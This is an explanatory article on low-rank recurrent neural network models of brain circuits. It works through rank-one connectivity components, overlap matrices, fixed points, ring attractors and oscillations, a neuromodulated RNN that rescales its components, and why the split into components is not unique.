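# Low-Rank Recurrent Networks: Connectivity as a Sum of Rank-One Components

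## What does it mean to write recurrent connectivity as a sum of rank-one components?

A recurrent neural network is a set of model neurons that send signals to one another in loops, so its activity at any moment depends on its recent activity. Neuroscientists use such networks to model brain circuits, either designing the connections by hand or training them until the network performs a task. A network of N neurons has N² possible connections, whose strengths form a square table called the connectivity matrix. In a low-rank recurrent network, this matrix is the sum of a few rank-one components, which are simple matrices that can each be built from only two lists of N numbers.

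Training can produce a connectivity matrix that works without showing why it works, and a quarter of a million weights are too many to interpret one by one. In a low-rank network, a few collective variables, one for each component, capture the part of the activity that the recurrent connections generate. The aim is to explain what the network does by how these variables interact rather than by the N² individual weights.

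### The rate equation

Most of this literature starts from one equation. Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues (2020), in *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks*, use it in a standard form, which for neuron i reads

τ dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ φ(xⱼ) + Iᵢ(t)

or, for all neurons at once, τ dx/dt = −x + Jφ(x) + I(t). Here xᵢ is the total input current that neuron i receives. The function φ converts that current into a firing rate, which stands for how often the neuron emits electrical pulses, or spikes. The number Jᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, positive for an excitatory connection and negative for an inhibitory one. Iᵢ(t) is input from outside the network. The term −xᵢ makes the current decay when nothing sustains it, and the time constant τ sets how fast. Valente (2022), in *Low-rank network models of neural computations*, describes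 the same chain in biological terms: a synapse multiplies the sender's firing rate by its weight, the product adds to the receiver's input current, and a non-linear curve turns that current into the receiver's own rate.

Beiran and colleagues use the hyperbolic tangent for φ. This S-shaped curve is nearly straight for small inputs and flattens out at −1 and +1, so it allows negative firing rates, which no real neuron has. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017) use the same curve in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, the paper that set out the general theory, and they list positive rates among the biological constraints that their model lacks. Cimeša, Ciric and Ostojic (2023) point out in *Geometry of population activity in spiking networks with low-rank structure* that the units of these models also exchange continuous rates instead of the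 discrete pulses, or spikes, that real neurons exchange.

### One outer product, worked by hand

The outer product of two vectors m and n, written m nᵀ, is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is mᵢ times nⱼ. Dividing it by N gives a rank-one component. Take a network of four neurons with

m = (2, 1, −1, 2) and n = (1, 2, 0, −1).

The component m nᵀ/4 then contains these connection strengths:

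| | from neuron 1 | from neuron 2 | from neuron 3 | from neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to neuron 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| to neuron 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| to neuron 3 | −0.25 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| to neuron 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |

Every column is a multiple of m and every row is a multiple of n. The matrix therefore has rank one, because rank is the largest number of columns that are linearly independent. Columns are linearly independent when none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

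Suppose the four neurons fire at rates r = (0.5, 0.5, 0.2, −0.5). The recurrent input to neuron 1 is 0.5 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.2 + (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 1. The same calculation for the other three neurons gives 0.5, −0.5 and 1. The input vector is therefore (1, 0.5, −0.5, 1), which is 0.5 times m.

This happens for any rates because (m nᵀ/N) r equals m times nᵀr/N, which is a single number. Here it is (0.5 + 1 + 0 + 0.5)/4 = 0.5. With rates (−0.4, 0.2, 0.9, 0.8) it is −0.2, and the neurons receive −0.2 times m. With rates (0.6, −0.2, 0.7, 0.2) it is zero, and the neurons receive no input from the component even though all four are active. The rates can change the size and sign of this input but not its direction across the neurons.

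Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic describe m as determining the output pattern and n as selecting the inputs that give rise to it, so m is called the output vector and n the selection vector. A neuron can have a large entry in one vector and a zero entry in the other. In the example, neuron 3 receives input from the component, but its own rate doesn't affect any neuron because its entry in n is zero.

In the table, neuron 1 excites itself and neurons 2 and 4 but inhibits neuron 3. This is biologically unrealistic because real neurons follow Dale's law, by which a neuron forms only excitatory or only inhibitory connections. An output vector with entries of both signs violates this law.

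### From one component to a sum

A network of rank R has R such components that add up:

J = (1/N) [ m⁽¹⁾n⁽¹⁾ᵀ + m⁽²⁾n⁽²⁾ᵀ + … + m⁽ᴿ⁾n⁽ᴿ⁾ᵀ ].

We can extend the example with a second component that has output vector (0, 1, 1, 0) and selection vector (1, 0, 2, 1). For the first set of rates above, the second selection vector gives (0.5 + 0 + 0.4 − 0.5)/4 = 0.1. The neurons now receive 0.5 times the first output vector plus 0.1 times the second, which is (1, 0.6, −0.4, 1). Given the output vectors, the numbers 0.5 and 0.1 determine the input to all four neurons, and two numbers would also be enough for four thousand neurons with two components.

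Each neuron sums contributions from all N neurons. The factor 1/N makes individual weights of order 1/N, which keeps this sum at a moderate size as N grows.

Writing a matrix as a sum of outer products is in itself no restriction, because the singular value decomposition does it for any matrix. This standard result of linear algebra states that

J = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where the u vectors have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and so do the v vectors. The singular values s₁, s₂ and so on are never negative, and by convention the largest comes first. The rank of the matrix is the number of singular values above zero. Beiran and colleagues obtain their components in this way: each output vector is a rescaled u, and each selection vector is the matching v with the singular value multiplied in. The single component in the table has one non-zero singular value, the length of m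 times the length of n divided by N, which is √10 × √6 / 4, or about 1.94.

*High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) also writes the recurrent weight matrix of a trained network as a sum of rank-one modes. The i-th mode is the i-th singular value times the outer product of the i-th pair of singular vectors. This is one of many ways to split the matrix into rank-one components that give the same sum.

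A network is low-rank when R is far smaller than N. An unrestricted matrix for N = 512 neurons has 512² = 262,144 entries and can need as many as 512 components. With R = 2, the four vectors contain 2RN = 2,048 numbers, 128 times fewer. Doubling N with R fixed quadruples the number of matrix entries but only doubles the number of vector entries. The saving shrinks as R grows and disappears at R = 256, half the number of neurons, where 2RN is again 262,144.

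Notation differs between papers, which can confuse readers who move from one to another. Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, use m for the weights of the external input. Mastrogiuseppe, Carmona and Machens (2025), in *Stochastic activity in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, give both vectors length one and use a separate number k for the strength. *JEDI* (2026), which presents a method for inferring connectivity from neural recordings, stacks all output vectors into one matrix and all selection vectors into another.

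| Work | Form of the low-rank part | Output vector | Selection vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic | sum of m nᵀ/N | m, "right-connectivity vector" | n, "left-connectivity vector" |
| Beiran and colleagues | sum of m nᵀ/N | m, left singular vector | n, right singular vector times singular value |
| Ger and Barak | u vᵀ/N | u | v |
| Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues | k m nᵀ | m, of length one | n, of length one |
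| *JEDI* | MNᵀ | columns of M | columns of N |

The first two rows are both correct, even though they use "left" and "right" differently. For a single component, m is both a left singular vector of the matrix and a right eigenvector, which means the matrix only rescales it. In the example, multiplying the matrix by m gives 0.5 times m.

### Overlaps and the cloud of neurons

That factor of 0.5 is the overlap between m and n. The overlap of two vectors a and b is their scalar product divided by the number of neurons:

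(1/N) Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ.

For the example it is (2 + 2 + 0 − 2)/4 = 0.5. Two vectors have zero overlap exactly when they are perpendicular. The quantity nᵀr/N from the worked example is an overlap too, between the selection vector and the firing rates. An external input pattern likewise has an overlap with each selection vector. (Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues leave out the division by N, since their vectors already have length one.)

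Each vector has one entry per neuron. Beiran and colleagues call a neuron's entries on all the vectors its loadings, a term they borrow from factor analysis. In a network with R components and N_in input patterns, each neuron has R loadings on the output vectors, R on the selection vectors and N_in on the input vectors. These 2R + N_in numbers are the neuron's coordinates in a space called the loading space, and the whole network is a cloud of N points in that space.

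With only its first component and no external input, the example network has a two-dimensional loading space, where a neuron's first coordinate is its loading on m and its second is its loading on n. The four neurons are at (2, 1), (1, 2), (−1, 0) and (2, −1), and these points determine every connection in the network. The connection from neuron 1 to neuron 2 is neuron 2's first coordinate times neuron 1's second coordinate, divided by four, which gives 1 × 1 / 4 = 0.25, as in the table.

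The overlap of m and n can also be computed from the cloud, by averaging the product of the two coordinates over all neurons. No single neuron determines it, and renumbering the neurons doesn't change it. A network of 512 neurons with R = 2 and one input pattern is a cloud of 512 points in five dimensions. The overlaps describe how that cloud is stretched and tilted, and can be computed without a list of which neurons are connected.

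### Earlier networks of the same form

Matrices of this kind were in use long before anyone studied them as a class. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, refers to earlier theories of linear associative networks, which used such matrices to pair each stimulus with a response. In each pair, the response pattern corresponds to the output vector and the stimulus to the selection vector.

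Hopfield's network stores patterns of on and off neurons as memories. He rewrites each pattern as a list of +1s and −1s, takes the outer product of the list with itself, and adds up the results over all memories. Each memory contributes one component whose output and selection vectors are identical. He then sets each neuron's connection to itself to zero, which subtracts a multiple of the identity matrix, so strictly speaking only the sum before this step has low rank. Even that sum's rank is not always small, because the number of memories a network can hold grows with its size. Hopfield found that N neurons can hold about 0.15N memories before recall errors become severe, which means about 15 components for 100 neurons.

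A second line of work arrived at the same form through feedback. Sussillo and Abbott (2009), in *Generating Coherent Patterns of Activity from Chaotic Neural Networks*, start from a network with random connections and add a readout unit, whose output z = wᵀr is a weighted sum of the firing rates r. Fixed random weights u carry z back to every neuron. In the simplest version of their method, which follows work by Jaeger and Haas from 2004, training changes only the N readout weights w. The feedback gives neuron i the extra input uᵢ(wᵀr), the same input it would receive if the matrix u wᵀ were added to the random connectivity matrix. The feedback weights are therefore the output vector of a rank-one component, and the readout weights are its selection vector.

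Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic observed that several approaches with different goals share this structure, including Hopfield networks, trained feedback loops, and the Neural Engineering Framework of Eliasmith and Anderson. The last is a method for designing networks that carry out chosen computations, and like trained feedback loops, it feeds the output of readout units back into the network. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic defined a class of models with this structure, in which the connectivity matrix is the sum of a random matrix and a low-rank one. Unlike Hopfield's components, theirs may have different output and selection vectors, and the vectors of one component may be correlated with those of another. They also assume that the low-rank part is weak and independent of the random part. Training a feedback loop does not guarantee this, because the readout weights adapt to the particular random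 connections around them. Later work, including that of Beiran and colleagues, often drops the random part.

Ger and Barak show how small the description can get. In a network with one component, one input, one output and a linear φ, four overlaps determine the output for any input, however many neurons there are, provided the network starts at rest. Since a low-rank matrix can approximate any matrix to some degree, Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic conjectured more broadly that low-dimensional structure in the connectivity determines what recurrent networks in general compute. They offered this as a working hypothesis for analyzing trained networks, and left open the conditions under which a low-rank network approximates a full one well.

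## What changes when several components act together?

A network with R components has R collective variables, κ₁ to κ_R, each of which gives the amount of activity along one output vector. To see why these numbers are enough, take a network without external input. Since the recurrent input is a weighted sum of the output vectors, any other part of the activity fades with time constant τ. What remains is

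x = κ₁m⁽¹⁾ + … + κ_R m⁽ᴿ⁾.

Beiran and colleagues put this sum into the rate equation and obtain one equation per component:

τ dκᵣ/dt = −κᵣ + (1/N) Σᵢ nᵢ⁽ʳ⁾ φ(κ₁mᵢ⁽¹⁾ + … + κ_R mᵢ⁽ᴿ⁾).

These R equations hold exactly for a network of any size. Each external input pattern adds one variable, which follows the input with a lag of about τ.

Every κ appears inside φ in every equation, so the components can affect each other in two ways. The selection vector of one may overlap with the output vector of another, and all components act through the same neurons, whose firing rates depend non-linearly on the summed activity.

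### The overlap matrix

The first kind of influence is easiest to see when activity is weak. Then φ(x) ≈ x, and the equations become

τ dκᵣ/dt = −κᵣ + Σₛ Oᵣₛ κₛ, with Oᵣₛ = (1/N) Σᵢ nᵢ⁽ʳ⁾mᵢ⁽ˢ⁾.

The numbers Oᵣₛ form the R-by-R overlap matrix. A diagonal entry Oᵣᵣ is the overlap between component r's own two vectors and measures how strongly that component feeds back on itself. An off-diagonal entry Oᵣₛ measures how strongly activity along output vector s drives component r.

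The four-neuron example has output vectors (2, 1, −1, 2) and (0, 1, 1, 0) and selection vectors (1, 2, 0, −1) and (1, 0, 2, 1). All four of its overlaps equal 0.5. With a self-feedback of 0.5, either component alone would only slow the decay of activity, increasing the time constant of κ from τ to 2τ. When both components are present, each also drives the other. The two output vectors add up to the pattern (2, 2, 0, 2), and multiplying this pattern by the full connectivity matrix returns it unchanged, so it would persist forever in a linear network.

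An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix rescales an eigenvector. J leaves (2, 2, 0, 2) unchanged, so this vector is an eigenvector of J with eigenvalue 1. The overlap matrix O also has eigenvalue 1, because it leaves the weights (1, 1) unchanged. In general, J and O have exactly the same non-zero eigenvalues. Multiplying J by a sum of output vectors with weights c gives another such sum, with weights Oc, so if O rescales c by a factor λ, J rescales the sum by λ too. Conversely, J can only produce sums of output vectors, so every eigenvector of J with a non-zero eigenvalue must be such a sum. We can therefore find the non-zero eigenvalues of a rank-two network of 512 neurons from a two-by-two matrix.

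In the linear approximation, activity along an eigenvector with a real eigenvalue λ changes at the rate (λ − 1)/τ. It grows if λ is above 1 and decays if λ is below 1. Off-diagonal entries affect the eigenvalues only when they form a loop. If component 1 drives component 2 but component 2 does not influence component 1, the eigenvalues are the two diagonal entries, however strong the one-way influence is. That influence can still cause large transient activity in component 2.

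### How a shared gain makes components compete

Growth cannot continue indefinitely, because the hyperbolic tangent flattens out. To work out how this stops growth, suppose the network is very large and forms a single population, in which each neuron's loadings come from the same Gaussian distribution with mean zero. Suppose also that the loadings on the output vectors have variance one and are uncorrelated with each other. In a rank-two network, the input κ₁mᵢ⁽¹⁾ + κ₂mᵢ⁽²⁾ then has a Gaussian distribution across neurons with variance ρ² = κ₁² + κ₂², where ρ is the distance of the network's state from the origin in the plane of the two collective variables.

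A standard result called Stein's lemma states that, for Gaussian variables with mean zero, the average of n times φ(x) equals the covariance of n and x times the average slope of φ. The equations of Beiran and colleagues for a single population follow from it:

τ dκᵣ/dt = −κᵣ + G(ρ) Σₛ Oᵣₛ κₛ.

This equation differs from the linear one only by the factor G(ρ), the slope of the hyperbolic tangent averaged over all neurons. This average gain is 1 at the origin and falls as activity grows, because more neurons reach the flat part of the curve. It is about 0.67 at ρ = 0.84 and 0.5 at ρ = 1.34. The gain multiplies every overlap, and the product is an effective coupling, which changes with the network's state. At ρ = 1.34 all effective couplings are half as strong as at the origin, whichever component caused the activity.

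Suppose a network's overlap matrix has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1.5). Neither component drives the other, and each has enough self-feedback to grow from weak activity. If only the first component existed, κ₁ would grow until the gain fell to 0.5. Feedback would then balance decay, since 2 × 0.5 = 1, and κ₁ would settle at 1.34, or at −1.34 if it started negative. These two states are stable fixed points, meaning that the network stays in them and returns to them after a small disturbance. The second component alone would have stable fixed points at κ₂ = ±0.84, where the gain is 1/1.5.

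With both components present, only the first pair is stable. At κ₁ = 1.34 the gain is 0.5, so a small amount of activity added along the second output vector changes at the rate −1 + 1.5 × 0.5 = −0.25, in units of 1/τ, and dies out. At κ₂ = 0.84 the gain is two thirds, and a small amount of activity along the first output vector changes at the rate −1 + 2 × 2/3, or about +0.33. It grows until the network reaches one of the first pair, where κ₂ is zero. From any starting point where κ₁ is not zero, the ratio of κ₂ to κ₁ shrinks steadily, because both components have the same gain but the first has a larger overlap.

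Components with zero overlap still affect each other, because each lowers the gain on which the other depends. In a linear network they would be independent. They also interact this way when external input drives the activity. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic describe a network with four mutually perpendicular vectors as a superposition of two independent rank-one networks, and in their example the input overlaps with only one of the selection vectors. An input that overlapped with both would activate both components, and in their equations each component's activity contributes to the variance that sets the common gain.

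Beiran and colleagues show that, for any rank, activity at a fixed point belonging to an eigenvalue λ changes along the eigenvector of another eigenvalue λ′ at the rate −1 + λ′/λ. Activity can therefore grow in at least one direction at every such fixed point except those of the largest eigenvalue, so only those can be stable. If all eigenvalues are real and different, a single population of this kind has at most two stable fixed points, however many components it has. Several populations with different gains can have more. The rule also holds when the eigenvectors are not perpendicular, which changes the directions of the fixed points but not their stability.

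### A ring and an oscillation

When the largest eigenvalue is not unique, no single component comes to dominate. If the overlap matrix has rows (2, 0) and (0, 2), for example, feedback amplifies κ₁ and κ₂ by the same factor, so their ratio never changes. The state moves straight outward or inward until it reaches a circle of radius 1.34 around the origin. Every point on this circle is a fixed point, and the circle is called a ring attractor. A network can store a continuous quantity, such as an angle, as a position on the ring. At 30 degrees, κ₁ = 1.16 and κ₂ = 0.67. The angle depends on the ratio between the two variables, so neither component stores it alone.

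The ring requires exactly equal overlaps, which a finite network with randomly drawn loadings doesn't have. If the overlaps were 2 and 1.98, small displacements from the winning states would shrink with a time constant of 100τ. In simulations with 1,000 neurons, Beiran and colleagues saw activity move quickly to the predicted ring and then drift slowly along it, usually to one of two stable fixed points. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic had earlier found the same slow drift in networks that also contained random connections.

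External input can also destroy the ring. In the calculations of Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic, an input pattern that overlaps with neither selection vector shrinks the ring but leaves it intact. If the pattern overlaps with one selection vector, only one stable point remains, along that component's output vector. The network can therefore hold an angle only until such an input arrives.

In both networks so far, the off-diagonal overlaps are zero. Non-zero overlaps of opposite sign can produce an oscillation. For example, if the overlap matrix has rows (2, −1) and (1, 2), activity in component 1 drives component 2 up, while activity in component 2 pushes component 1 down. If κ₁ starts positive and κ₂ starts at zero, κ₂ rises, and once it is positive it pushes κ₁ down through zero. The negative κ₁ then drives κ₂ down, and once κ₂ is negative it pushes κ₁ up again.

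The eigenvalues of this matrix are the complex numbers 2 + i and 2 − i. If θ is the angle of the state in the plane of κ₁ and κ₂, the equations separate into

τ dρ/dt = −ρ + 2ρG(ρ) and τ dθ/dt = G(ρ).

The distance ρ again settles at about 1.34, where the gain is 0.5. The angle then advances at 0.5/τ, so a full turn of 2π takes 4πτ, or about 12.6τ. With a time constant of 20 milliseconds, the network would oscillate about four times per second.

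For this type of matrix, Beiran and colleagues found that the frequency is the imaginary part of the eigenvalue divided by the real part, and simulations of finite networks agreed with the formula. Stronger self-feedback therefore slows the oscillation. It increases the amplitude, which lowers the gain and so weakens the effective coupling that rotates the state. Raising both diagonal entries from 2 to 4 would double the period to 8πτ.

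A component can take part in an oscillation without any self-feedback. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic constructed a network in which only the first component has a positive overlap between its own two vectors, while the cross-overlaps have opposite signs and equal size. It oscillates if the self-overlap is above 2 but less than twice the size of the cross-overlaps. If it is more than twice their size, the eigenvalues are real and the network can instead settle into one of two stable states. (These conditions assume that the random part of the connectivity is weak.)

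Oscillations and fixed points also compete. Beiran and colleagues show a rank-three network in which a real eigenvalue of 1.6 produces a pair of fixed points, and a complex pair of eigenvalues with real part 1.2 produces an oscillation. In the equations for infinitely many neurons, a state that starts exactly in the plane of the oscillation keeps cycling. In simulations with 1,000 neurons, small deviations from the plane grew until the network reached one of the fixed points. The oscillation can thus shape the activity for a while even though it is not stable.

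### What happens when one component is deleted or rescaled

A natural way to find out what a component does is to remove it and see what changes. Multiplying a component by a constant multiplies its row of the overlap matrix by that constant, and deleting it sets the row to zero. The three examples respond as follows:

| Rows of the overlap matrix | Intact network | Without component 1 | Without component 2 | Component 2 at half strength |
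|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) and (0, 1.5) | two stable states, κ₁ = ±1.34 | κ₂ = ±0.84 | κ₁ = ±1.34 | κ₁ = ±1.34 |
| (2, 0) and (0, 2) | ring of radius 1.34 | κ₂ = ±1.34 | κ₁ = ±1.34 | κ₁ = ±1.34 |
| (2, −1) and (1, 2) | oscillation with period 4πτ | κ₂ = ±1.34 | κ₁ = ±1.34 | oscillation with period 6πτ |

Without component 2, all three networks have the same two stable states, even though component 2 contributed something different to each. Removing it from the first network leaves the stable states unchanged, but this doesn't mean it has no function, because it can hold a state of its own when component 1 is missing. Weakening component 1 by 30 percent, without deleting it, moves the stable states to the second output vector, because component 1's self-feedback drops from 2 to 1.4, below component 2's 1.5.

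The ring is far more fragile. Weakening component 2 by only 10 percent leaves only two stable states, and the activity drifts toward them with a time constant of about 10τ. Weakening both components by 10 percent shrinks the ring but preserves it.

In the oscillating network, each component alone would be a memory with two states, and the network oscillates only when the two act together. The oscillation continues while component 2 has between about 0.38 and 2.62 times its original strength, and its period approaches infinity at both limits. Outside this range, the eigenvalues are real and the network settles into a fixed state. Doubling both components doesn't change the period, because the ratio of the eigenvalues' imaginary part to their real part stays the same.

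Deleting a component also differs from removing its interactions. If we set the two off-diagonal entries of the oscillating network to zero, both components remain and the network becomes a ring attractor. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* uses both interventions on trained networks, rescaling single components in some simulations and setting selected entries of the equivalent matrix to zero in others. The results of either intervention depend on how the connectivity matrix was split into components, since a different split would give different rows to delete.

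### A second network that rescales the components

Rescaling may also be something that brains do. Neuromodulators, such as dopamine, are chemicals that change the strength of synapses. *Low Tensor Rank Learning of Neural Dynamics* (2023) models slow changes in this way, with learning that rescales fixed rank-one components from one trial to the next. Costacurta, Bhandarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation*, let the scaling vary within a trial. Their neuromodulated RNN consists of a low-rank network with state x, which produces the output, and a smaller dense network with state z, which controls the strength of each component:

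τ_z dz/dt = −z + W_z φ(z) + B_z u(t)

τ_x dx/dt = −x + [s₁m⁽¹⁾n⁽¹⁾ᵀ + … + s_R m⁽ᴿ⁾n⁽ᴿ⁾ᵀ] φ(x) + B_x u(t)

s = σ(A_z z + b_z).

Both networks can receive the external input u(t) through the weights B_z and B_x. The matrix W_z contains the small network's internal connections, and A_z and b_z turn its state into one scaling signal per component. The function σ keeps every signal between 0 and 1, so the small network can weaken a component or switch it off but cannot reverse its sign. Costacurta and colleagues write ℓ and r for the two vectors and leave out the factor 1/N. In their timing and multitask experiments, the small network's time constant is ten times as long as the large network's, because biologists believe that neuromodulators act relatively slowly.

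Each signal multiplies one row of the overlap matrix by a factor that changes over time. The effect is simplest in a linear network where the two vectors of each component are identical, have length one and are perpendicular to those of every other component. There the variable for component k decays with time constant τ_x/(1 − s_k). If s_k is 0, it fades with the ordinary time constant τ_x. If s_k is 0.9, it lasts ten times longer, and if s_k is 1, it doesn't fade at all. This control over decay resembles the forget gate of a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a widely used recurrent network that learns when to keep or discard stored information. Costacurta and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an LSTM can reproduce the dynamics of their model.

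Their first task tests timing. The network receives a "measure" cue, a "wait" cue and a "go" cue. After the last, it must produce a steadily rising output that lasts as long as the interval between the first two. For a linear network with one component, the theory predicts what the scaling signal must look like. Once activity outside the output vector has faded, the output f minus its constant offset d is proportional to κ, so the equation for κ can be solved for s:

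s(t) ≈ (1/λ) [1 + τ_x f′(t)/(f(t) − d)],

where λ is the scalar product of m and n, and f′ is the slope of the output. Holding the output constant requires sλ = 1, so that feedback exactly replaces what decays. Moving it further from its offset requires a larger value. The signal of a trained network closely matched this prediction, both for the intervals used in training and for new ones. With one component, the task thus dictates the scaling signal almost completely.

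For networks with three components, Costacurta and colleagues compared their model with an ordinary low-rank network, a standard dense recurrent network and an LSTM. They trained ten networks of each type on four intervals and then tested shorter and longer ones. All types had similar numbers of parameters, which meant very different numbers of neurons:

| Network | Neurons, timing task | Neurons, four-task test |
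|---|---|---|
| Neuromodulated, rank 3 | 100, plus 5 in the small network | 100, plus 20 in the small network |
| Ordinary low-rank, rank 3 | 106 | 100 |
| Dense | 31 | 18 |
| LSTM | 15 | 8 |

The neuromodulated, dense and LSTM networks all learned the four training intervals accurately, but the neuromodulated networks had consistently lower errors on new intervals. A typical low-rank network failed to reproduce the new intervals, whether short or long.

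The three scaling signals of a trained network followed different stages of the task. Between the wait and go cues, the first signal differed between short and long intervals. The third peaked earlier for shorter intervals and appeared to help end the rising output. To test these roles, Costacurta and colleagues held one signal at a time near its initial value. Performance suffered in every case, most of all when they held the first or third signal. With the third held constant, the network could no longer adjust the slope of its output to the interval.

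This experiment shows that the third component's strength has to change during a trial. It doesn't show that the component measures time by itself, because holding a signal constant leaves the component in place but gives it the wrong strength at some moments. As in the two-component examples, a wrong strength in one row can change the whole network's behavior.

In the second test, Costacurta and colleagues examined whether the same components could serve a new task. In each of four tasks, the network receives an angle and must output either the same angle or the opposite one. The angle either stays visible or disappears before the response, in which case the network has to store it. They trained networks on three of the tasks, leaving out the one that requires storing an angle and outputting its opposite. They then froze all weights of the large network and retrained only the small one on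 the fourth task. Only the small network received the signal that identified the task. For the other types of network, they retrained the input weights instead.

The neuromodulated networks performed the fourth task about as well as the dense networks and LSTMs, and considerably better than the ordinary low-rank networks. The input weights of the low-rank network outnumbered all the weights of the small network, so the number of retrained weights doesn't explain this advantage. The output and selection vectors stayed fixed, so the new task required only a different schedule of strengths for the same three components.

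While an angle was visible, the activity of one of these networks spread out into a ring. Once the angle disappeared, the activity shrank back toward the center, but the angle could still be read from its direction. Costacurta and colleagues call this a ring attractor, but on a ring of fixed points the activity would have stayed at the same distance from the center. The network may therefore have stored the angle in a slowly fading pattern rather than a stable state.

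In the third task, the network receives a position q, then 25 integers, and must then report the integer at position q. Costacurta and colleagues added connections from the large network back to the small one. LSTMs and neuromodulated networks solved the task, while most low-rank and dense networks with the same number of parameters failed. In one network with eight components, some scaling signals switched between 0 and 1 at a time that depended on q, and others went to zero. The small network's state settled at a point that encoded q, and the large network's state later settled at a point that encoded the requested integer. Because the set of active components changed during a trial, no single overlap matrix could describe the network for the whole trial.

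In these experiments, Costacurta and colleagues used networks of up to about 100 neurons and did not compare them with neural recordings. None of the comparison networks had a second network that supplied extra input instead of scaling the components, so the experiments cannot separate the benefit of scaling from the benefit of having a slow second network. *Modeling Neuromodulator-Driven Cortical Dynamics with Low-Rank Recurrent Neural Networks* compares four possible mechanisms, including additional input, using models trained on recordings from the prefrontal cortex of mice and measured levels of the neuromodulator norepinephrine. In a related model from *Volume Transmission Implements Context Factorization to Target Online Credit Assignment*, neuromodulator concentrations determine both how strongly parts of the connectivity act and which parts change during learning.

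## Is there one correct way to split the connectivity into components?

For any rank above one, infinitely many sets of rank-one components add up to the same connectivity matrix. Any two components, for example, satisfy

m⁽¹⁾n⁽¹⁾ᵀ + m⁽²⁾n⁽²⁾ᵀ = ½(m⁽¹⁾ + m⁽²⁾)(n⁽¹⁾ + n⁽²⁾)ᵀ + ½(m⁽¹⁾ − m⁽²⁾)(n⁽¹⁾ − n⁽²⁾)ᵀ.

On the right-hand side, the products m⁽¹⁾n⁽²⁾ᵀ and m⁽²⁾n⁽¹⁾ᵀ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Both sides give every connection the same strength, so they describe the same network. They differ only in how they split the connectivity into components.

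The four-neuron network from the earlier examples shows why this matters. If we move the factor ½ into the selection vectors, its new components have output vectors (2, 2, 0, 2) and (2, 0, −2, 2) and selection vectors (1, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, −1, −1). With a linear φ, deleting a component has these effects:

| Split | Rows of the overlap matrix | Without component 1 | Without component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
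| Original | (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | activity decays with time constant 2τ | activity decays with time constant 2τ |
| Sum and difference | (1, 0) and (0, 0) | no feedback remains, and activity fades | the pattern (2, 2, 0, 2) persists forever |

The pattern (2, 2, 0, 2) persists in the original split because two components support each other equally, while in the new split one component sustains it alone. Both descriptions are correct, but deleting "component one" removes different connections in each.

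To state the general rule, we can collect the output vectors as the columns of a matrix **M** and the selection vectors as the columns of a matrix **N** (in bold, because N is the number of neurons). For any invertible R-by-R matrix **A**,

J = **MN**ᵀ/N = (**MA**)(**A**⁻¹**N**ᵀ)/N,

because **A** and its inverse cancel. The columns of **MA** are the new output vectors, and the rows of **A**⁻¹**N**ᵀ are the new selection vectors. Every split of a rank-R matrix into R components has this form. Since **A** has R² entries, R² of the 2RN numbers in the vectors are redundant, which is 4 out of 2,048 for a rank-two network of 512 neurons.

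The collective variables change from κ to **A**⁻¹κ, and the overlap matrix changes from O to **A**⁻¹O**A**. Its eigenvalues stay the same, but its entries can all change. For example, in a network with overlap rows (2, 0) and (0, 1.5), two components of unequal strength compete without driving each other. If the new output vectors are the sum and difference of the old ones, divided by √2 to keep their variance at one, the overlap matrix has rows (1.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 1.75). The same network then consists of two equally strong components that excite each other. Deleting either of these new components leaves a self-feedback of 1.75, and the activity settles at a distance of about 1.10 from the origin, along the sum or the difference of the old output vectors. Deleting either original component does not lead to these states.

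Recording more activity would not show which split is right. Kim, Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Connectivity Distributions from Neural Dynamics Using Flows*, show that the activity of a low-rank network determines its collective variables only up to an invertible linear map, which leaves the choice of **A** free. Even this result requires external input that varies over time, because under constant input, changes in the output vectors, the input vectors and each neuron's constant bias can compensate for one another. When Kim and colleagues tested their method on simulated networks, they used linear regression to align the inferred variables with the true ones before comparing the connectivity.

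### Perpendicular vectors do not mean separate components

A convention can single out one split, such as the singular value decomposition, which Beiran and colleagues use. *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs* (Valente, Pillow and Ostojic, 2022) also uses it, to define a unique representation. Beiran and colleagues state that this decomposition is unique apart from the signs of the vectors, but this is true only if the non-zero singular values all differ. If two of them are equal, we can rotate the two corresponding output vectors and the two selection vectors by the same angle to get another valid decomposition.

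When two singular values are nearly equal, a one percent error in the weights can also change the components considerably while barely changing the network. For example, adding 0.01(u₁v₂ᵀ + u₂v₁ᵀ) to the matrix 1.01 u₁v₁ᵀ + 0.99 u₂v₂ᵀ rotates its singular vectors by 22.5 degrees.

Even a unique decomposition does not always separate the dynamics. The original split of the four-neuron network is its singular value decomposition, with singular values of about 1.94 and 0.87. The two output vectors are perpendicular, and so are the two selection vectors, but each component still drives the other because its output vector has an overlap of 0.5 with the other's selection vector. The decomposition does not constrain this overlap. In the sum-and-difference split, neither component drives the other, but the output vectors (2, 2, 0, 2) and (2, 0, −2, 2) are not perpendicular.

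The network that Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic describe as a superposition of two independent rank-one networks meets the stricter condition that all its overlaps are zero. They remain zero for every choice of **A**, so the overlap matrix does not distinguish the original two components from any others.

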